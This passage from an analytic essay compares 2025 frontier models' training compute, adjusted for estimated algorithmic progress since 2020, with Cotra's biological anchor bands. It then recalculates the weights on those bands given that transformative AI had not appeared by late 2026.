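The estimate is very uncertain, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, using updated data. The article's author, who worked on the 2024 paper, acknowledges the paper's weakest assumption, that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth might be up to nine times slower. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later also estimated threefold growth, with an interval of twofold to fortyfold.

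Models approach full marks on benchmarks within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. To get around this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fits one capability number to each model and one difficulty number to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

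To separate algorithms from compute, they wrote capability as

**C = k × ln(F) + b**

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a gain of about sixfold a year.

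For example, GPT-5's capability is 1.05 higher than GPT-4's, which the formula, with *k* = 0.168, equates to about 520 times as much compute. GPT-5 used only about 2.4 times as much, so better methods must account for the remaining factor of roughly 220, or about ninefold a year over the 29 months between the releases. GPT-5's compute is a rough guess, but doubling it would only lower the rate to about sevenfold a year.

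The value of *k* matters more. It is based on twelve Llama models, four from each generation. Llama 1 and 2 imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

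Epoch AI also makes a cruder comparison that, unlike these two studies, starts in 2020, the date that matters for Cotra's bands. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The rise in MMLU scores with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models suggests that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. The evidence is thin because it rests on one pair of models and one old test.

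### The cost of catching up

Estimated rates are much higher when they measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The usual method is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it, and measure how fast the compute they used fell over time. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimates of this kind have a median of 16-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's table. His overall guess was twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. The title of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives an even higher figure.

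Only a few models sit at any one capability level, so the estimates can be absurd. At one level in Scher's data, the estimated reduction in compute is 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold a year.

The choice of starting model is also a problem. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objected that its result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think the developers of those models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next developer to reach the same level then looks much more efficient, even if its methods are only a little better than its competitors' existing methods.

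Catch-up rates help predict how soon a smaller company could afford a known capability. They are a poor basis for comparison with Cotra's bands, which describe the least compute that good researchers would need. That comparison should start from the efficient models of 2020 rather than a wasteful one.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

The annual rates above rely on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

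They began with small versions of the Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in GPT-3 and nearly every later language model. They changed one component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions, including the one from the Transformer itself, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total reduction at small scale was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

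They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about eightfold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

A second improvement that grows with scale came from changing how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that parameters and data should grow together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this as the correction of a mistake, which seems right. The mistake wasted little compute in small models but more in large ones, and correcting it reduced the compute needed at the 2023 scale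 3.7-fold. All the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted gave a combined 2.6-fold reduction. Multiplying the three reductions gives about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

If this is right, much of the progress that earlier studies measured came from a few old ideas that saved more compute as training runs grew, rather than from a stream of new ideas. It also means that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern Transformers seems to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over a plain Transformer.

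The second starting point is closer to the one Cotra used. Developers already had the Transformer in 2020, so its 352-fold gain should not count. The remaining factors of 3.7 and 2.6 multiply to a little under tenfold by 2023. Some of that gain also came before 2020, so the rate since then is about twofold a year at most. The 2024 estimate of threefold a year needs the same correction. Ho and Besiroglu's team attributed a 60-fold gain to the Transformer, and removing it from their 22,000-fold total leaves about 370-fold over a decade, or 1.8-fold a year.

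The same results make it risky to apply a multiplier measured on small models to large ones. Experiments on small models will understate the gain at the frontier if the best improvements only help when more compute is used. The comparison with the bands requires even more extrapolation, because a 2020-equivalent figure might be as high as 10^29 FLOP and nobody has run 2020 methods at anything like that scale. The 2020 recommendations would have wasted more and more compute as models grew, so the true multiplier could be larger than any researchers have measured.

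This paper alone is limited evidence. Its LSTM experiments all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. It also covers nothing after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far in treating the bias towards large scale as conclusively shown, but it explains the implication clearly. Economists usually model capability as compute multiplied by a single number for algorithmic quality. If better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them, that number would have to vary with the amount of compute.

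### What the rates include

Part of the disagreement between the estimates comes from what they count.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range given | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Besiroglu's team | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pretraining, including better data |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Mostly pretraining, with some post-training and thinking time |
| Scher | 20× | 2–200× | The cost of matching an earlier model |
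| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | none | Network design and use of compute, up to 2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× | Public data and training methods, in very small models |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | All training, including post-training |

Better data may have reduced the compute needed more than better training methods have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training methods and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest method by a factor of 3.7. The oldest data was a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest came from a much larger scrape of the web, filtered with a classifier trained to pick out useful text.

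The two kinds of improvement had a combined rate of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold, so they seem to overlap, as the components did in Gundlach's experiments. Patel and Han, however, describe them as mostly independent, because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores.

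Their rate is probably too low for frontier models, which use about ten million times as much compute. Patel and Han point out that many improvements to model design keep very large training runs from breaking down, which makes the extra compute usable, but save no compute in small models. Careful filtering, however, may help large models less, since they have room to learn from mediocre text too. The experiment also left out synthetic data (text written by other models), which the leading companies use widely.

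It is debatable whether better data should count at all in this comparison. Cotra's bands already assume the right data, so multiplying by the whole gain from better data would count some of it twice. The overlap is hard to estimate because nobody in 2020 knew what the right data would look like.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, also distorts the measurements because the larger model's compute goes uncounted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier language model and took 3% of the compute to train. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled and still found rapid progress, so distillation can't explain all of the progress.

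Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence because companies publish little about how much compute it takes. The move to reasoning models was equivalent to roughly a tenfold saving in pretraining compute, as the previous section explained. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that individual post-training techniques were usually equivalent to a fivefold to thirtyfold saving. Anthropic has used a figure of threefold a year for post-training in its safety policy, but called it informal and gave no reasoning.

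Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 suggests that most of the recent gain came from this stage. GPT-4.5 scores 0.49 above GPT-4 on the Rosetta Stone scale, which corresponds to about 18 times as much compute. The hardware evidence suggests that it used about 13 times as much, so better methods contributed only a 1.4-fold gain in nearly two years. The same calculation gives a gain of about 220-fold for GPT-5, which came out six months later. GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is far too little to explain the difference. GPT-5 differed mainly in being trained as a reasoning model.

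GPT-5's score of 2.65 is for its high-effort setting, in which it reasons at length, so part of the improvement comes from compute used to answer each question. Counting the whole improvement as a saving in training compute therefore overstates the saving. Some of that part should still count, though, because a 2020 model could not have made good use of the same time to think.

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the dominant source of recent growth in model capabilities. Outside measurements support a weaker claim for the years up to 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year and that better algorithms alone would have raised it by about 0.3, a little over half. The share may well have been higher since then, given how little compute most of Anthropic's 2026 models used.

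Algorithmic progress may also have sped up after 2025. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. It analyses the losses discussed earlier, which come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist. Adding compute also lowers loss, so this is not a measurement of algorithmic progress, but it is a reason not to apply rates from before 2026 to the newest models.

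### A range for the comparison

For models up to the end of 2025, algorithmic progress of twofold to tenfold a year seems reasonable, with about fivefold as a central figure. Progress of threefold a year in pretraining comes to 243-fold over five years. Multiplying by ten for reasoning training gives about 2,400-fold, or just under fivefold a year. The extra factor of ten should not apply to models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so threefold a year is a better figure for them.

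Twofold is the right lower end because it is roughly the pretraining gain left after excluding the Transformer, which Cotra's 2020 baseline already includes. It also allows for her concern that benchmark scores overstate progress towards a transformative model, and for the data already assumed in her bands. Lower rates come from image recognition or from language models millions of times smaller than those considered here.

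The upper end, tenfold a year, is Epoch AI's best guess for all kinds of training progress together, and it is close to the ninefold a year that Ho and colleagues found among the models with the best algorithms. It is probably too high as an average over the five years. The most optimistic reading of the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b is fivefold a year, and multiplying the total gain by ten to account for reasoning raises that only to about eightfold. Epoch AI also doubts that its own figure can hold over long periods, because it would imply that DeepSeek-V3 is a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which had a fairly similar design and was built less than six years earlier.

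## Which compute bands had frontier models reached by the end of 2025?

When compute is converted to its equivalent with 2020 algorithms, the largest training runs of 2025 had passed the lifetime median of 10^28 FLOP but probably not the short-horizon median of 10^31. The largest, xAI's Grok 4, used the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP if algorithms improved threefold a year, or about 4 × 10^30 if they improved sixfold. At either rate, the genome median and the medians above it were at least hundreds of times higher than Grok 4's total.

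### Raw compute

Without an adjustment for better algorithms, no model had reached the median of any anchor by the end of 2025. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 1/20 of the lifetime median and 1/20,000 of the short-horizon median. Epoch AI counts Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, so for most of the period even the largest runs used no more than a hundredth of the lifetime median. Before Cotra lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, her lifetime median was 10^27 FLOP, about twice what Grok 4 used.

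In its 2022 projection, Epoch AI also expected raw training compute to reach none of the anchors' medians by 2025. It expected compute to reach the lowest, the lifetime median, around August 2030, with an interval from January 2029 to May 2038. That date seems to assume a lifetime median near 10^29 FLOP, because Epoch AI projected 10^28.67 FLOP for 2030 and still counted no median as passed. Under the same projection, compute would reach Cotra's own lifetime median of 10^28 FLOP in about 2028 or 2029.

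A training run could reach the lifetime median sooner. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still reported in November 2026, a run twenty times the size of Grok 4's would come just under two years after it, around the middle of 2027. But the largest known run has not grown that fast. A summary that Epoch AI published in the second half of 2026 still listed Grok 4 as the largest. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks its forecasters whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime median, before June 2027.

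### Cotra's own rates

With the halving times Cotra assumed, by July 2025, five years after her draft, the lifetime median falls to 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, about seven times Grok 4's compute, and the short-horizon median falls to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 6,000 times Grok 4's compute. No model had reached any median under these assumptions either.

Cotra's slow growth rates compound over time. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 review by John Crox that multiplies the growth in raw compute by the growth in efficiency. The product grows about 3.6-fold a year using Cotra's numbers and 10.7-fold using Epoch AI's data. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000. Starting from about 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, Cotra's rate gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025, while Epoch AI's gives 1.4 × 10^28, just past the lifetime median.

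### Converting each model

A model-by-model conversion uses this formula:

**2020-equivalent compute = training compute × g^t**

Here *g* is the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency and *t* is the number of years from July 2020 to the model's release. For GPT-4, *t* is 2.7. If efficiency triples each year, the multiplier is about 19, which raises GPT-4's training compute from 2.1 × 10^25 to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

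The table uses annual gains of threefold and sixfold, the central estimates of the two main studies of language models. Fivefold, a reasonable middle figure for reasoning models, falls between them. The last column gives the annual gain needed for each model to just reach the lifetime median.

| Model | Training FLOP | Years after July 2020 | At threefold | At sixfold | Gain needed to reach 10^28 |
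|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.7 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.0 | 3 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 | 4.0× |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 | 7 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^30 | 2.0× |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.7 × 10^26 (midpoint) | 4.6 | 4 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^30 | 2.2× |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 5.0 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^30 | 1.8× |
| GPT-5 | 5 × 10^25 | 5.1 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 4.5 × 10^29 | 2.8× |

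Grok 4 exceeds the lifetime anchor's median if algorithmic progress was faster than 1.8-fold a year. Plausible estimates start at about twofold, so this result hardly depends on which one is right. GPT-4 falls short of the median unless progress was tenfold a year, which is far too fast for a model without reasoning training.

If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were the first models to cross the threshold, in February 2025. If it improved sixfold a year, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have crossed it in December 2023, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The later date is more believable because much of the sixfold gain comes from reasoning training, which Gemini 1.0 Ultra did not have.

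The next table gives Grok 4's distance from each median in orders of magnitude.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Raw compute | At threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 1.3 short | 1.1 past | 2.6 past |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 4.3 short | 1.9 short | 0.4 short |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6.8 short | 4.4 short | 2.9 short |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 7.8 short | 5.4 short | 3.9 short |
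| Long horizon | 10^38 | 11.3 short | 8.9 short | 7.4 short |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 14.3 short | 11.9 short | 10.4 short |

The choice of rate matters most for the short-horizon median. If efficiency improved threefold a year, Grok 4 would need about 80 times more compute to reach that median. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and at that rate Grok 4 would need about 20 times more. It would need about six times more at fivefold and 2.6 times more at sixfold. Grok 4 reaches the median only if efficiency improved more than 7.2-fold a year, which is possible but in the upper part of the range.

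No reasonable rate of algorithmic progress brings Grok 4 up to the medium-horizon median. At tenfold a year, the top of the range, its training compute is equivalent to 5 × 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 1/600 of the median. For Grok 4 to reach the median by mid-2025, algorithms would have had to improve about 36-fold every year.

The distances to the higher medians are also less certain than they appear in the table. Researchers measured these rates on text prediction and benchmark scores, where feedback comes quickly. A method that reduces the compute needed for next-word prediction may reduce it by less for a skill that takes days or months to assess. Cotra instead assumed that requirements would fall somewhat faster for the longer horizons, but she had no measurements of long-horizon training to support this.

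### Two models from the same summer

Multiplying every model's training compute by a number that depends only on its date ignores differences in efficiency between models released around the same time. GPT-5, which Epoch AI called a new state-of-the-art model, came out about a month after Grok 4 and at least matched it with a tenth of the compute by the figures above, or a fifth by Epoch AI's own comparison.

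Two equally capable models should have the same 2020-equivalent compute, but the formula gives Grok 4 about nine times as much as GPT-5. It counts all of xAI's extra compute as extra capability, although much of it apparently made up for less efficient training.

Gaps of this size are common. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimated how much benchmark performance different developers get from their compute, after allowing for release dates. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times more efficiently and Microsoft 60.5 times. Some of Microsoft's lead may come from distillation. The paper also found that, within a single developer, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At a threefold improvement per year, a 41-fold gain takes almost three and a half years.

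The problem is worse here because the comparison focuses on the largest runs. A company that trains less efficiently needs more compute to keep up, so the right multiplier for the models trained with the most compute will tend to be smaller than average.

Estimating from capability avoids some of this. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, GPT-4's 2020-equivalent compute is 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Multiplying that by 520, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Ho and colleagues' scale, gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for GPT-5. This estimate depends heavily on *k*, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. A *k* one-fifth higher would give about 7 × 10^28, and one-fifth lower about 10^30. The estimate of 2 × 10^29 may be slightly too high because GPT-5's score includes the benefit of long reasoning.

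That is close to the 1.2 × 10^29 the formula gives for Grok 4 if xAI's methods improved the equivalent of threefold a year. GPT-5 would get the same figure if OpenAI's methods had improved about 4.6-fold a year since 2020, which is near the middle estimate for reasoning models. A sixfold rate for Grok 4 assumes more efficiency than xAI seems to have had. I would therefore put the frontier of mid-2025 nearer 10^29 than 4 × 10^30, with the short-horizon median somewhere between ten and a hundred times higher.

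### Errors, dates and double counting

Errors in the compute estimates are unlikely to change the finding that Grok 4 passed the lifetime median. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent 246 million H100-hours on the model, scaling up from Grok 3 on the basis of public statements that it calls "often vague". Running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed about 8.9 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so they must have averaged 56% of full speed if the total was 5 × 10^26. At a more usual 40%, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26. Adjusted at threefold a year, Grok 4 would then come to about 9 × 10^28, still well above the median of 10^28. The estimate of 5 × 10^26 would have to be twelve times too high for Grok 4 to fall back to the median.

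At threefold a year, GPT-5 is only 30% above the lifetime median, and its compute figure is a rough guess, so it could easily be above or below the median. GPT-4.5 is more likely to be above it, because even the low end of its hardware estimate, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, converts to about 2 × 10^28.

The choice between training and release dates matters a little more. A model reflects the methods its developer had when training it, and *Slowdown After 2028* notes that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 in 2022, well before its release. Counting from the middle of 2022 halves GPT-4's figure to about 2 × 10^26 at a rate of threefold a year. Dating Grok 4 six months earlier lowers its figure to 7 × 10^28 at threefold and 1.6 × 10^30 at sixfold. Release dates are still the better choice because the studies behind the annual rates mostly use them too, so a steady delay between training and release largely cancels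 out.

Moving the date forward has a larger effect. At sixfold a year, a run of Grok 4's size using the methods of December 2025 would convert to about 9.5 × 10^30 FLOP, very close to the short-horizon median. At threefold, it would convert to 2 × 10^29. No known run of that size came out in those months, but the example shows that a crossing date means little when the rate is so uncertain.

Another possible error is to count algorithmic progress twice, by both lowering the compute requirement and raising the effective compute of a model. Either adjustment alone gives the same result. Dividing the short-horizon median by 243 gives 4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is about 80 times Grok 4's raw compute, and multiplying Grok 4's compute by 243 instead leaves the same gap. Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model avoids the error by adjusting only the available compute for better algorithms and comparing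 the result with a fixed requirement.

Adjusting both the median and Grok 4's compute would change the answer. Cotra's rates lower the short-horizon median to 3 × 10^30 by mid-2025, and a sixfold annual gain raises Grok 4's compute to 4 × 10^30. Comparing these adjusted figures makes Grok 4 appear to have passed a median it had not reached.

### Medians and lower tails

The short-horizon median is uncertain. Other estimates put it at 10^32 or 2 × 10^32 FLOP, and Grok 4's training compute falls short of these by a factor of 26 to 50, even assuming algorithmic efficiency has improved sixfold a year.

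However, most of each band's lower half lies far below its median, and the training compute of frontier models had reached well into some of these lower halves. Cotra's adjustment for small amounts of compute allows a rough estimate of how far. She assigned no probability to amounts below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, left the probabilities above 10^27 FLOP unchanged, and reduced those in between on a sliding scale. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime band, about 10% in the short-horizon band and less than 5% in each of the others.

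If the short-horizon band is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and centred on 10^31, losing 10% in this way implies a standard deviation of about 4.5 orders of magnitude. Grok 4 would then be above roughly 25% of the remaining band at threefold a year, and 40% at sixfold. The same calculation for the lifetime band gives about 60% and 75%, but these figures are less reliable because that band has a long upper tail.

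If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, Grok 4's effective training compute is just under 3 × 10^29 FLOP, the rough lower edge of the medium-horizon band. If it improved sixfold a year, Grok 4 is inside the band, about one order of magnitude above that edge.

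## Does the absence of transformative AI count against the lowest bands?

The absence of transformative AI counts modestly against the lowest bands. Developers have trained models with more compute than the lifetime median, and none had transformed the world economy by late 2026. A simple calculation lowers Cotra's weight on the lifetime hypothesis from 5% to about 2%, and on the short horizon from 20% to about 16.5%.

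Each band spreads probability over the amounts of compute that might be enough to train a transformative model. If developers use a certain amount without producing one, the true requirement is probably higher, so the part of each band below that amount no longer counts. Hypotheses with much of their band in that range lose weight to the others, because the weights still have to add up to 100%.

### The discount Cotra applied in 2020

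Cotra reasoned this way in 2020 when she ruled out amounts below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and discounted those up to 10^27. She cut the probability of 10^24 FLOP by three-quarters, 10^25 by half and 10^26 by a quarter.

Nobody had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2020, so Cotra could not point to failed attempts at that level. She relied instead on the efficient-markets idea that investors quickly take up any large and obvious opportunity for profit. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have spent hundreds of times more. If that had been enough for a transformative model, Cotra would have expected some company to have trained one already, or at least models with a massive economic impact. She told Filan that she found it very hard to believe that a transformative model would cost $1 million to train. She thought the lack of such a model was not evidence for or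 against a price of $30 billion.

Her other argument was that technologies usually improve gradually. Under the lifetime hypothesis, a transformative model might have been only a few years away in 2020. The value machine learning added each year would then have jumped from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, without passing through the levels in between. She would also have expected investors to value AI far more highly than they did.

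Cotra says the discount reduces the lifetime hypothesis's weight by almost a factor of two, although a 30% loss only divides the weight by 1.4. Her final weights of 5% and 20% already include the discount. Without it, they would have been about 7% and 21%.

Critics who expected transformative AI within about five years thought this was too harsh. They told Cotra that she trusted markets too much and was ruling out their view in advance, and she admitted to Filan that she was, to some extent. Companies might also have good reasons to pass up such an opportunity, since they tend to avoid risk when the sums are this large and much of the benefit might go to the rest of society. Filan added that a company worried about existential risk would have reason not to build the model, but Cotra did not expect companies to be so altruistic.

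Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who commented on the draft, thought the update should be small because it relied on guesses about how markets would behave in the years before transformative AI. He also thought it was one-sided, and that the highest bands should lose weight too. The AI boom of 2020 was a little smaller than he would have expected if one more order of magnitude of compute were enough for transformative AI, but much bigger than he would have expected if fifteen more were needed. Cotra replied that her low weights for the long horizon and evolution anchors already reflected this kind of evidence.

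The dispute about the discount matters less now, because developers have since trained models across the whole range she discounted. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, Llama 3.1 405B reached the equivalent of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in July 2024. For anyone who treats these runs as conclusive, the discounted and undiscounted weights lead to the same answer, because the runs rule out the same low amounts of compute in both cases.

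### Has AI already transformed the economy?

By Cotra's definition, no. A tenfold acceleration of the world economy would mean growth of around 30% a year.

US growth is far slower than that. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. The average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). At 4.3% a year, the economy would take more than sixteen years to double.

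It is also unclear whether U.S. economic growth has sped up. A chart by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* shows annual rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Because growth varies so much from quarter to quarter, one strong quarter is weak evidence that it has sped up.

Cotra's definition is about the world economy, and the US produces roughly a quarter of world output. For the world to grow by 30% a year while the US grew by 4.3%, the rest of the world would have to grow by almost 40%.

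AI affects these figures mainly through investment. Econbrowser reports that AI investment contributed heavily to US growth in the third quarter, but the net effect was more modest because companies imported much of the equipment. Even the domestic part mostly reflects what companies expect from AI, because a new data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the models it runs ever make anyone more productive.

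AI could also be very useful to many firms without meeting the definition. Cotra thought in 2020 that models that got feedback within minutes during training could automate more than 5% of valuable human work or make it much more efficient. Her examples included customer service, routine programming and booking appointments. She also pointed out that technology had already automated most of the work people did in 1500, which was mainly farming, with little or no long-term effect on the share of people who could find jobs.

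AI revenue would have to be enormous to count as evidence of a transformation. Cotra expected a transformative model to add hundreds of trillions of dollars a year, which is more than the world economy produces today.

### Repeating the update with 2025 compute

The same reasoning applies to Grok 4, the largest 2025 model. Its training compute was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, if algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year. The calculation below treats each band as a bell curve in orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of three. It is only illustrative because it ignores the truncation Cotra had already applied and makes the bands narrower than hers.

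For the lifetime hypothesis, the steps are:

1. Grok 4's figure is 10^29.08 FLOP, and the median is 10^28, so Grok 4 is 1.08 orders of magnitude above the median.
2. Dividing 1.08 by the standard deviation of 3 gives 0.36. About 64% of a bell curve lies below that point and 36% above it.
3. Multiplying the old weight of 5% by 36% gives 1.8%.
4. The same calculation for every hypothesis gives products that add up to 89.8%. Dividing 1.8% by 89.8% gives a new weight of 2.0%.

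| Hypothesis | Old weight | Share of band above Grok 4 | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 36% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 74% | 14.8% | 16.5% |
| Genome | 10% | 93% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 96% | 28.9% | 32.2% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Evolution | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| None of these | 10% | 100% | 10.0% | 11.1% |

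The two simplifications almost cancel out. With the wider, truncated bands from the previous section, about 60% of the lifetime band and 25% of the short-horizon band fall below Grok 4's training compute, compared with 64% and 26% here. Updating with those bands gives a little over 2% for the lifetime hypothesis, 17% for the short horizon and 31% for the medium horizon.

The weights change so little because the absence of transformative AI was likely under all of this reasoning's starting weights taken together. The products add up to about 90%, so someone with Cotra's weights would have given about a 90% chance that this much compute would not be enough. Her full model implied an even lower chance of transformative AI in the near future, and in the 2021 interview with Filan she put it at 3% for the next five years. The illustration gives a higher chance, about 10%, largely because training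 compute and algorithms both improved faster than she had assumed.

The update also leaves only the top 36% of the lifetime hypothesis's band, with a median of about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the original short-horizon median of 10^31. The version that stood out in 2020, in which a fairly small training run would be enough for transformative AI, has lost most of its support.

On the same assumptions, there is still about a 5% chance that the next tenfold increase in 2020-equivalent compute would be enough to train a transformative model.

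### Reasons for a smaller or larger update

The table assumes that if Grok 4's compute had been enough for transformative AI, the effects would already be obvious. If there were instead an even chance of seeing no effects yet, only half of the probability below Grok 4's level should be removed. The lifetime weight would then fall to 3.6% rather than 2%, and the short-horizon weight to about 18%.

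The effects might not be visible partly because researchers need time to learn how to use a given amount of compute. Cotra's bands allow a few years for this, and Cotra mentions two to five years when discussing the lifetime hypothesis. By December 2026, only 17 months had passed since Grok 4's release. Using only models at least two years old lowers the level tested to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the level for Llama 3.1 405B. The update then gives 3% for the lifetime hypothesis and 18.5% for the short horizon.

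The allowance for effort also creates some double counting. It includes training techniques that researchers could develop in those few years, while Grok 4's figure includes credit for all algorithmic progress since 2020. Without that credit, Grok 4's raw compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would leave the lifetime hypothesis at 3.5% and the short horizon at 19%. Removing all the credit goes too far, since some of the progress came from work Cotra's allowance doesn't cover, but the right percentages may be somewhere between these and the ones with full credit.

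Growth may also lag behind a transformative model, because companies can need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. But Cotra's definition limits how much of the missing growth this lag can explain. She told Filan that a transformative model released into the world at the time would double the economy within a couple of years, so a model that needed twenty years to do that would not meet her definition.

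It is harder to judge whether anyone has used this much compute well. The comparison with GPT-5 suggests that xAI did not get the most out of Grok 4's compute. Companies also train models to sell them, so they need to finish on time and keep running costs down. And as Cotra told Filan, developers might be able to afford the compute but lack the right data or training environments, which she assumed they would have when she set her bands.

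This objection is somewhat persuasive, but a defender of the lifetime hypothesis could make it after any training run that doesn't produce transformative AI. It should become less persuasive as more companies try different methods at the same scale.

People also disagree about what "transformative" means, and Cotra acknowledged to Filan that her definition lacked concreteness. The bands estimate the compute needed for tenfold faster growth. Someone who requires only an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, without a particular growth rate, might think that existing models already qualify or soon will. Meeting that easier definition would presumably take less compute, so they would need to move the bands down before comparing them with real models.

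Faster algorithmic progress would justify a larger update. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, Grok 4's figure rises to 4 × 10^30 FLOP, and the calculation gives about 1% for the lifetime hypothesis and 13% for the short horizon.

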